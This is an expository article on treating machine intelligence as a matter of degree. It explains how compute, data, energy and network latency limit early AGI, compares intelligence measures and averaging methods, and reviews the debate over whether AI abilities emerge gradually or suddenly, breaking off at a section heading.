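# Machine Intelligence as a Matter of Degree: How Compute, Data, Energy and Network Speed Limit Early AGI

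## What is being measured, and what an AI system runs on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can do the wide range of mental work that people do, rather than a single task such as playing chess. Writers tend to picture it in one of two ways. Some treat AGI as a threshold, and a system counts as AGI from the date it crosses it. Others place a system on many scales, such as arithmetic or remembering what a user told it last week, and hold that no point on any of these scales marks the arrival of general intelligence.

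Public announcements mostly treat AGI as a line that has or hasn't been crossed. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

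People can draw a line for AGI if they need one badly enough, and Microsoft and OpenAI put one in a contract. Under the agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced, Microsoft kept certain exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI, and a panel of independent experts was to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached it. Six months later the two companies switched to calendar dates, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 however its technology develops, according to Microsoft (2026). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, takes this to be the end of the AGI clause. He also recalls a press report that an earlier, undisclosed agreement had used a financial threshold, tying AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors.

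Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind use the second picture in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They follow their laboratory's earlier framework in treating intelligence as "a continuous, multidimensional construct", and they propose comparing each system with a sample of adults on ten separate faculties, from perception to social cognition. Formal measures of intelligence, some of them purely mathematical, make the same idea more precise. On this view, abilities differ in degree and grow at different rates, and how far they grow depends on the resources that go into the system.

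*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the uneven growth. It scores GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) out of ten on each of ten abilities. The total rose from 27 to 57. Mathematics went from 4 to 10 and on-the-spot reasoning from 0 to 7, while the ability to store new long-term memories stayed at 0. Researchers call such a profile jagged. Two models are limited evidence of a trend, and weighting the abilities equally is a choice, but the total alone would clearly hide most of what a user of GPT-5 needed to know. The paper also sets a finishing line at 100 points, so it treats AGI as both a matter of degree and a threshold.

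The second picture does not imply that progress is slow. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect no large jumps in general ability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. But they do not assume any limit on progress per calendar year, because AI could speed up the research itself. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from AI Snake Oil, also denies that any threshold of capability has special significance, but expects the economic effects to take decades. People who agree that there is no such threshold can therefore disagree widely about pace, so claims about pace need separate evidence.

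An AI system that scores badly on half the scales can still do damage with the abilities measured by the other half. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told a summit in India in February 2026 that jagged abilities let us drop the idea of an "AGI moment". According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he also warned of systems "extremely stupid and weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands". Careful measurement remains important without a dividing line for AGI, and *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) reasonably argues that a continuum calls for more precision than a yes-or-no test.

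### What counts as early AGI

There is no agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues define it by a well-educated adult's range and level of skill. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people, because different problems need different abilities and some of those abilities conflict with each other.

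Part of the trouble is that these definitions concern different things. AI Snake Oil sorts them by whether they refer to a system's effect on the world, its inner workings or its behaviour in controlled tests. OpenAI's definition concerns effects, and AI Snake Oil objects that no laboratory could test whether a system meets it. For instance, whether an AI system outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether society allows the system to run experiments on people. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to prefer a definition based on what the system itself can do, even though developers can train for tests of behaviour.

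AGI here means a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks, which is close to how Genewein and colleagues use the term. Early AGI means the first such systems, while they are still expensive, uneven and limited in number. They are almost certain to be uneven because current models already exceed people in many respects, as Genewein and colleagues note. A system that reaches the median on its weak abilities will therefore be far above it on others. Early systems will be expensive and limited in number because of the machinery they run on.

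### From training data to a finished answer

The leading AI systems of 2026 are built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Training produces the model, and inference means running the finished model to do work. The example below follows one model through both phases, using invented round numbers that are realistic enough to show the proportions.

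Training starts with data, such as web pages, books and computer code. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Suppose the developer has collected 10 trillion tokens. Data is the first resource that training uses up, in that a model learns less from a second pass over the same page than from a first pass over a new one.

The model itself is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* describes them as the billions of numbers that represent what a model knows. Say that this model has 100 billion. At the outset their values are random, and so are the model's predictions. Training then repeats one short cycle:

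1. The model receives a stretch of text and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token.
2. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that really came next and computes an error.
3. Working backwards through the formula, the software finds for each parameter whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would have reduced the error.
4. It nudges all the parameters a little in the helpful direction, and the next stretch of text comes in.

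All of this is arithmetic, and the unit for it is the FLOP, one operation such as an addition or a multiplication on decimal numbers. A prediction takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as much again, which makes six in all. The training compute of the example is therefore

6 × 100 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

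The small raised number in 10²⁴ counts the zeros, and each extra zero is one order of magnitude, a factor of ten. From 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ is two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold. People in the field use these units because their estimates are rarely accurate to better than a factor of two or three, and because the quantities change so much that finer distinctions hardly matter. In a typical example, Genewein and colleagues estimate from past trends that the computation a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to one order of magnitude a year. This is the growth in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

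A FLOP count is an amount of computation, while a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. An AI chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second would need about 475 years for the example run. Ten thousand such chips would need 17 days if they could divide the work perfectly. Developers therefore use many chips at once, which makes communication between chips a necessary resource. Each chip, or group of chips, works on a different share of the text and computes its own set of nudges. The chips have to exchange and combine these results before the next cycle, or they would soon be training different models. If one cycle covers 10 million tokens, the run has a million cycles, so the exchange has to happen every 1.5 seconds for 17 days, and chips do no useful work while they wait for data.

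It still draws power. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, the 10,000 chips need 15 megawatts and use about 6 million kilowatt-hours over the whole run. Energy is the fourth resource, after data, compute and communication. Shah and colleagues, drawing on an analysis by Sevilla and others, consider much the same limits on larger training runs: power supply, chip supply, data and latency.

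Any link between computers has a bandwidth and a latency, which are easy to confuse. Bandwidth is how much data the link moves per second, and latency is the delay before data begins to arrive, however small the amount. A container ship from Shanghai to Rotterdam has high bandwidth because it carries thousands of containers in one trip, but it also has high latency because even a single parcel takes weeks to arrive. Adding ships would move more cargo per month without getting the first parcel there any sooner.

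At two bytes per parameter, the example model takes up 200 gigabytes, and a link of 100 gigabits per second can move it from New York to London in 16 seconds. Ten such links in parallel would cut this to 1.6 seconds. Adding links would not shorten the latency, the delay before the first byte arrives, which is about 28 milliseconds because light in glass fibre takes that long to cover the distance. Engineers can usually buy more bandwidth, but to reduce latency they have to move the machines closer together or remove steps along the way.

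After training a model on collected text, developers normally train it further on examples of good answers and on problems where software can check the result. On these problems, the model produces its own attempts and the training software strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, so some of the training data comes from computation. Developers rely on scaling laws to decide how large a model to build and how much text to give it. These are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute.

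A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so conversations with users do not change them. This partly explains why Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory. AI Snake Oil observed in 2025 that even a far more competent system designed like OpenAI's o3, which can search the web and use other software, would be unable to learn new skills from experience without further training.

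Inference begins when someone sends the model a question. The model processes the question's tokens together and computes probabilities for the next token. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the following token. Each token requires about two FLOP per parameter, or 200 billion FLOP in the example. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token (the active parameters) need fewer. The chips also have to fetch those parameters from memory for every token, which often limits speed more than the arithmetic does.

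A model cannot write the thousandth token of an answer before it has the 999th, so adding chips does not shorten the wait for an answer the way it shortens a training run. Many current systems write thousands of tokens of working notes before they answer, which improves the answer but lengthens the wait. Like training, inference uses compute, energy and communication, but it continues to use them after training ends, for as long as people use the model.

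### How capable, how fast, how many

A person has one brain, which runs at roughly one speed and which nobody can copy, so there is little need to separate how capable people are from how fast they work and how many of them there are. For AI, these three can vary separately because, as Genewein and colleagues note, an operator can run the same program on faster or slower machines, pause it and resume it later, and copy it perfectly, including everything in its memory.

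Suppose an operator has enough chips to run 1,000 copies of a model, each writing 50 tokens per second. If she doubles the number of chips, she can run 2,000 copies, but each will be no smarter or faster than before. If she instead replaces her chips with ones that compute and fetch data twice as fast, she can run 1,000 copies at 100 tokens per second, but they will still make the same mistakes. She could also keep her chips and switch to a model with ten times as many parameters. The larger model may well solve problems that the old one couldn't, but each token takes ten times as much computation, so she can run only about 100 copies at the old speed.

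Which of these she should want depends on the job. For a backlog of a thousand unrelated letters, she needs more copies. For a long calculation in which each step depends on the result of the last, she needs speed. For a problem beyond the model's abilities, she first needs a better model. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that capability includes both how many different tasks a system can do and how well it does each of them.

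Researchers disagree about whether to count speed as part of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues include it among their ten abilities, with tests of reading speed and reaction time. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and the network. They still think it is important and should be measured, since a system that fixes a programming fault in one minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours. Leaving speed out is better for studying physical limits, because otherwise the same model can gain points when its owner moves it to a newer data centre, even though what it knows and can work out has not changed.

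Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, draws a similar distinction for AI systems that do AI research. Gains in capability let them take over a larger share of the research tasks, while gains in efficiency raise the output per unit of compute on tasks they already do. In his model, with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers, progress becomes self-accelerating only if both kinds of gain come fast enough, and faster gains of one kind can't make up for slow gains of the other.

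Speed and the number of copies are not entirely separate from ability. A fast system with a deadline can use the time it saves to think for longer and give a better answer. Copies can also add up to something like ability, because an operator can put one hard problem to a model many times and keep the best attempt. Shah and colleagues cite work on programming problems in which the yield of correct solutions rose with the logarithm of the compute used for repeated attempts. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 therefore helped about as much as going from 10 to 100, but took ten times the compute. The method also needs some way to recognise the right answer, which a good set of tests can provide for a program but which is usually missing for a business plan.

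## Ways of measuring intelligence by degree

To place AI systems on a scale of intelligence, researchers have to choose which tasks count and how much weight each one gets. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a measure that counts every task a computer could in principle set. Most later measures use shorter lists of tasks and compare AI systems' results with people's.

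### Performance in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In each round of their setup, an agent, which may be a program or a person, receives an observation and a numerical reward from the environment and responds with an action. In one of their examples, the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think that seemingly any game, problem or test fits this format.

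They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

E is the set of all computable environments, those a program can simulate, including ones that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the total reward, never more than 1, the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The measure therefore combines an agent's expected rewards in infinitely many environments into a single number.

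Some such weighting is unavoidable, since infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the series, but its next value is 58. 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests because the rule behind it is simpler, and Legg and Hutter want agents that reason this way to do well on average.

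Nobody can compute the measure exactly. To find K for an environment, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those programs will ever stop running. This is the halting problem, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives as the reason the measure is incomputable. A practical test has to use a sample of environments instead. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests running an agent in many simulated environments and combining the results, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops a workable version.

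Sampling environments does not change how steeply their weights fall as complexity rises. With only three environments, of complexity 3, 5 and 10 bits, the weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simplest and nothing in the other two would score 0.113, while one that earns 0.5 in the simplest and a perfect 1 in the other two would score only 0.095. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same objection to the full measure, noting that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits but the score depends almost entirely on those below.

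The objection about the reference machine is more damaging. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, which in this theory means the reference machine. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a chess environment is very simple. For plain prediction this matters little, because changing the machine changes K by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no such guarantee holds once an agent acts on its environment. One construction gives great weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed routine and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. With those weights the routine is the best policy, however stupid it is, unless its expected future reward was already very low. The paper proves that a suitable choice of machine can bring any computable policy arbitrarily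 close to the maximum score, or bring AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to be optimal, arbitrarily close to the minimum. It concludes that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

These machines are contrived. People might agree on a natural one, but nobody has yet found a convincing candidate. The formula is useful as a precise statement of what a general measure would have to contain, but nobody can use it to determine which of two real systems is more intelligent.

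### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His measure takes into account how unfamiliar the tasks are to the system, what knowledge its designers built in, and how much experience it needed. If two systems reach the same skill on equally unfamiliar tasks, the one that started with less knowledge and practised less scores higher. For example, if two chess programs start with the same knowledge and come to play equally well, one that needed a thousand practice games scores higher than one that needed ten million, although a test of chess skill would rate them equally.

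This deals with a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems, on which developers can get a high score by training on enough examples. But a language model's prior experience is very hard to account for. Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what text it was trained on, and that text may include thousands of problems similar to the one on the test. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, adds that Chollet's formal definition also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so it has the same problems with computability and the reference machine.

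In practice, Chollet's idea is applied mainly in the ARC-AGI puzzles, which try to make earlier experience useless by giving the test-taker unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the third edition, a set of games, as a common denominator of "novelty, ambiguity, planning, and adaptation". A score on these games measures how well a system copes with unfamiliar rules, but it leaves out the data and computation the developer used beforehand, which were half of Chollet's point.

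Bennett would go further and include resources in the measure. He defines intelligence as adaptability, and counts both how fast a system adapts and how much energy it needs to do so. He also objects to scoring software in isolation, since the same program can succeed or fail depending on its hardware and surroundings. This describes real systems fairly, but a score that already includes energy is awkward to use for measuring how much ability a given amount of energy provides.

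### People as the yardstick

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems into a grid by performance and generality, without using mathematics. Performance is how well a system does compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people fluent in English. Generality is whether the system performs at that level on one clearly defined set of tasks or on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The grid's examples date from September 2023.

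| Level | Performance needed | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people hired online to do small tasks |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
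| 4, Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

According to Todd, the best general systems were still "emerging" in the 2025 update. The grid is easy to read and has room for systems above human level, but Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks determine a system's place in it, and they describe their own placements as approximate. A general system has to reach its level on most tasks but may do very badly on the rest, so two systems could share a cell while failing at entirely different things.

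Hendrycks and colleagues do specify the tasks. Their ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Besides the changes in mathematics and reasoning, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in reading and writing (6 to 10), hearing (0 to 6), vision (0 to 4), working memory (2 to 4) and general knowledge (8 to 9). Retrieval from long-term memory stayed at 4 and speed at 3. These scores are now old, and in August 2026 their website still listed no later model.

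A system can score at most ten points for any ability. A model that proves new theorems gets the same 10 for mathematics as GPT-5, so the scale can show how far a system falls short of a well-educated adult but not how far it exceeds one. Hendrycks and colleagues are more worried about substitutes for missing abilities, which they call "capability contortions". Many products feed a model a whole archive of documents with every request because it cannot remember them between requests. Others let it search the web because its recall is unreliable. These substitutes can look like memory in a short trial but fail in a job that lasts for weeks.

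Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 scores systems in percentiles instead of points. Burnell and colleagues distinguish eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add problem solving and social cognition, which they call composite because each draws on several basic faculties. For each faculty, evaluators would give the system and a large sample of people the same wide range of unpublished tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile shows the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty.

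A system's rating depends heavily on which people it is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, whereas Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the skill. A system that plays chess at the median level of all adults is a beginner, below the median of regular players. Even so, most people would fail to beat the adult median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would manage it, though the real share is higher because they are related.

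No system has such a profile yet, because many of the tests don't exist. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they launched a public competition to build evaluations. They also want to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users meet only the whole. A test of historical knowledge is a poor measure of a system's memory if the system can search the internet, but banning search makes the result a poor guide to how the system will perform at work. Burnell and colleagues would decide this test by test, as long as the people in the sample get the same tools.

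### AGI as a region on the scale

Genewein and colleagues combine the two approaches. They use the Legg-Hutter score as a hypothetical scale and define regions of it by comparison with people. AGI is the region around the median person. Artificial superintelligence is much higher, where a system outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The scale ends at AIXI, which real machines can approach but never reach. Because the scale is continuous and the two regions are far apart, they see no need to say exactly where either begins. A system as good as a human expert at everything would fall between them.

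Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the "competent" level of Morris and colleagues. This is not quite exact, because the median of skilled adults is above the median of all adults wherever a skill is uncommon. People also become more capable as their tools improve, so Genewein and colleagues measure AGI against today's individuals. They measure superintelligence against an imagined group of tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

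A system that scores at the human median on this scale may not resemble a median person. Genewein and colleagues caution that, although the Legg-Hutter score rises smoothly with compute for ideal algorithms, a real system's performance on real tasks may still be jagged compared with people's. Part of the reason is presumably that people are uneven too. Most can recognise a friend's face at once but need paper to multiply two four-digit numbers. A machine that improved at an even pace on both tasks would overtake people at very different times.

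### What an average hides

Suppose system A scores 90 out of 100 on nine abilities and 5 on the tenth, while system B scores 70 on all ten. Which is more general?

| Way of combining the scores | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 81.5 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 67.4 | 70 |
| Minimum | 5 | 70 |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten, so A's strengths easily make up for its one weakness. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, so a low score reduces the result more. The minimum counts only the weakest ability. Which system is "more general" therefore depends on the average used. The geometric means are close, and A would win by 70.7 to 70 if its weakest score rose from 5 to 8.

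The two averages suit different kinds of work. If a system faces many small tasks that each use one ability, and each score is the percentage of tasks it gets right, the arithmetic mean is its overall success rate and A is the better choice. If a job fails whenever any of the ten abilities fails, and the failures are independent, the chance of success is the product of the ten scores, which is 1.9 percent for A and 2.8 percent for B. The geometric mean always ranks systems in the same order as this product.

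Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, did the same with the published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 gets 58 on the arithmetic mean (one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues now report), 16 on the geometric mean and 0 on the harsher harmonic mean. The 16 is somewhat suspect, because GPT-5's zero for long-term memory should make the geometric mean zero. Fourati replaces that zero with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1 percent instead, the geometric mean would have been about 39.

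Fourati recommends averaging over the range of means from the arithmetic to the harmonic, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. He notes that versions of GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles, which is closer to 24 than to GPT-5's arithmetic mean of 58. A rough match on a couple of tests is weak evidence, since other tests would have matched the arithmetic mean better. His main criticism still holds, though. Using an arithmetic mean assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, and often it can't. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be severely limited, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

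### Whether one number is enough

A single score would lose little information if a model's result on one test predicted its results on the others. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, known as g. Researchers look for the same pattern in AI by arranging benchmark results in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then use factor analysis, or the related method of principal component analysis, to calculate how much of the variation one combined score can reproduce.

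*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one component accounted for about 80 percent of the variation among publicly available language models, and three components for about 97 percent. Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests and also found a strong general factor. Hendrycks and colleagues cite that study and another by Ren and colleagues for the finding that the abilities of AI systems correlate highly with the compute used in their initial training.

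The link with compute suggests that the general factor reflects differences in scale between models. Among children aged four to sixteen, vocabulary, height and running speed rise together because all three increase with age. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor that is really age, and it would shrink if the sample contained only ten-year-olds. Studies of models similarly mix small ones with very large ones. A general factor in such a sample shows that developers who spend more get models that are better at most things, but not that two models of the same size must have similar strengths and weaknesses.

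Two analyses from 2025 found more structure below the general factor. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,500 models, accounting for the many that are modified copies of the same base model. They found three linked factors: general problem solving, instruction following and mathematical reasoning. Burnham (2025) of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found a large general component and a smaller one that he named "Claudiness". Models that scored high on this second component, notably Anthropic's Claude models, were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and comparatively weak at vision and mathematics.

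Epoch AI nevertheless publishes a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Developers rarely run their models on the same tests, and old tests become too easy to separate new models, so a plain average is impossible. Epoch AI uses a method from Ho and colleagues (2025), benchmark stitching, which gives each model one capability value and each test a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is an S-shaped function of

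slope × (capability − difficulty).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. If the difficulty is 140 and the slope is 0.1, a model at 150 would score 73 percent and one at 130 would score 27 percent. A computer adjusts all the values together so that the predicted scores best fit the published ones. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one link the two, so GPT-4 and a model from 2026 can appear on the same scale even if they have no tests in common.

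The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15 percent more intelligence than 130. Genewein and colleagues consider stitching a sound basis for extrapolating trends, and one number is probably enough for that. But the method assumes a single dimension. A model that is unusually good at programming and bad at vision gets a score in between that depends on how many tests of each kind the collection includes.

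*Machine Psychometrics* similarly criticizes rankings in general, because the model with the higher score may also more readily invent facts or give in to a user who is wrong.

All these statistical methods also miss abilities that every model lacks. If all models score zero on a test, their scores don't vary, so the test can't affect a factor analysis or help rank the models in an index. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing long-term memories. Anyone choosing a system to run a project for several months needs to know that, although it isn't necessary for forecasting the field's growth.

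## Whether new abilities appear gradually or suddenly

If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't show how close the next model is to passing it. Scores may rise gradually over several years, or one new model may suddenly solve most of the test. The difference matters because gradual progress gives people some warning. Researchers began to debate this seriously in 2022, over a list of tasks that small language models failed and large ones could do.

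### Emergent abilities and the scoring rule

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models got almost no problems with two- and three-digit numbers right over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until accuracy rose sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP. For Google's LaMDA models, accuracy jumped similarly at 10²³ FLOP.

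GPT-3 and a later model, Chinchilla, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was at fault. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it beat chance, so more compute was enough.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p. If the digits are roughly independent, it gets all L digits right with probability p^L, which stays near zero as p first rises and then climbs steeply. When the three researchers scored the same GPT-3 answers by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly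 with model size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models were slightly better than chance.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, which both give either full marks or zero. If a model gives the right option a probability of 24 percent and the most likely wrong option 26 percent, it scores zero, but a shift of two or three percentage points toward the right option would give it full marks.

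Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide steady gains. They found that small models were assigning higher probabilities to the right answers even while their accuracy stayed near chance. But they could not predict from this the model size at which an ability would appear. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2024) still treated that as an open problem, although researchers could by then easily forecast a large model's average prediction error.

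### Twenty steps in a row

The formula p^L works for actions as well as digits. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 20 steps | Length of job finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | about 3 steps |
| 90% | 12% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | about 69 steps |

Smooth progress can look sudden when it is measured by finished jobs. A system's reliability per step may improve steadily from 80 to 99 percent, with no abrupt change inside the system, while the share of multi-step jobs it finishes stays near zero and then rises rather suddenly.

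The sudden curve can still reflect a real change in how useful a system is. A travel agent who wants an assistant to book whole trips needs every step to be right. If the assistant has an 80 percent chance of getting each step right, she would have to redo 99 trips out of 100, but at 99 percent she can hand most of them over. All-or-nothing scoring therefore suits her needs. The smooth curve is a better guide for a translator who can quickly fix single wrong words.

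*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula behind the last column, in which a model that gets each step right with probability p finishes a job of ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps half the time. When accuracy is already close to 100 percent, halving the error rate roughly doubles that length. An improvement from 98 to 99 percent looks trivial on a test of short questions, but it increases the length from 34 steps to 69. Progress on short tests can therefore appear to slow down while the length of feasible jobs keeps growing exponentially.

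The formula assumes that reliability stays constant and that the system never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues showed that neither is true of real models. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, and had it keep a running total as the words came up. Most of the models did the first step almost perfectly, but by the fifteenth round even the best model in this trial, Qwen3-32B, was error-free in fewer than half of its runs. Reliability fell partly because models make more mistakes when they see their own earlier ones. Larger models had this problem too, but models that write out their reasoning before they answer did not. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four steps in one go, while its reasoning version, R1, could do over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

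Repairing mistakes helps because it raises the share of steps that end up right. A system that gets 90 percent of steps right and then corrects half of its errors ends up with 95 percent right, so it finishes 36 of every 100 jobs that take 20 steps, instead of 12.

### What repeated training runs show

Neither side in the original argument had trained the same model many times. Training starts from random parameter values, and different starting values can lead to different results. Developers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't tell an effect of size from luck.

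Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition from hundreds of different starting points. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, models that had learned to add longer numbers and models that had not. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size.

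Suppose a training run has a 20 percent chance of learning a skill at one model size, 50 percent at the next and 80 percent at the one after. A developer who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump in ability, but the size at which it appears depends partly on luck. The model at the jump has really learned the skill, so the scoring rule does not explain the jump. However, the jump does not mark the smallest size at which a model can learn the skill. Zhao and colleagues found that models with only one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, so there was a minimum size, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

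*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined saved copies of a public model, Pythia, from many points in training, with ten runs at each of five sizes. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence it had already seen once. The probability it gave to the right token stayed close to zero for much of the training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Larger models made this jump earlier on average. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes made it, while some of the smaller models never did.

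The researchers also found a cause of the jump in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. The ability appeared when several heads settled into a useful pattern, such as attending to the previous occurrence of the same number. When the researchers inserted the later patterns into the copy of the model saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared there too.

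This is good evidence that some skills arrive abruptly, but the largest Pythia model in the study had only 410 million parameters, and the skills were very simple. Nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still treats it as contested whether abilities emerge suddenly. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that researchers use "emergence" both for sudden jumps in accuracy and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained, which adds to the confusion.

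A model's average score can rise steadily even if it learns each skill suddenly, as long as the skills are small, numerous and scattered over time. A forecaster could then predict the average score correctly without knowing which skill the model will learn next.

### A steady index and a leap on one test

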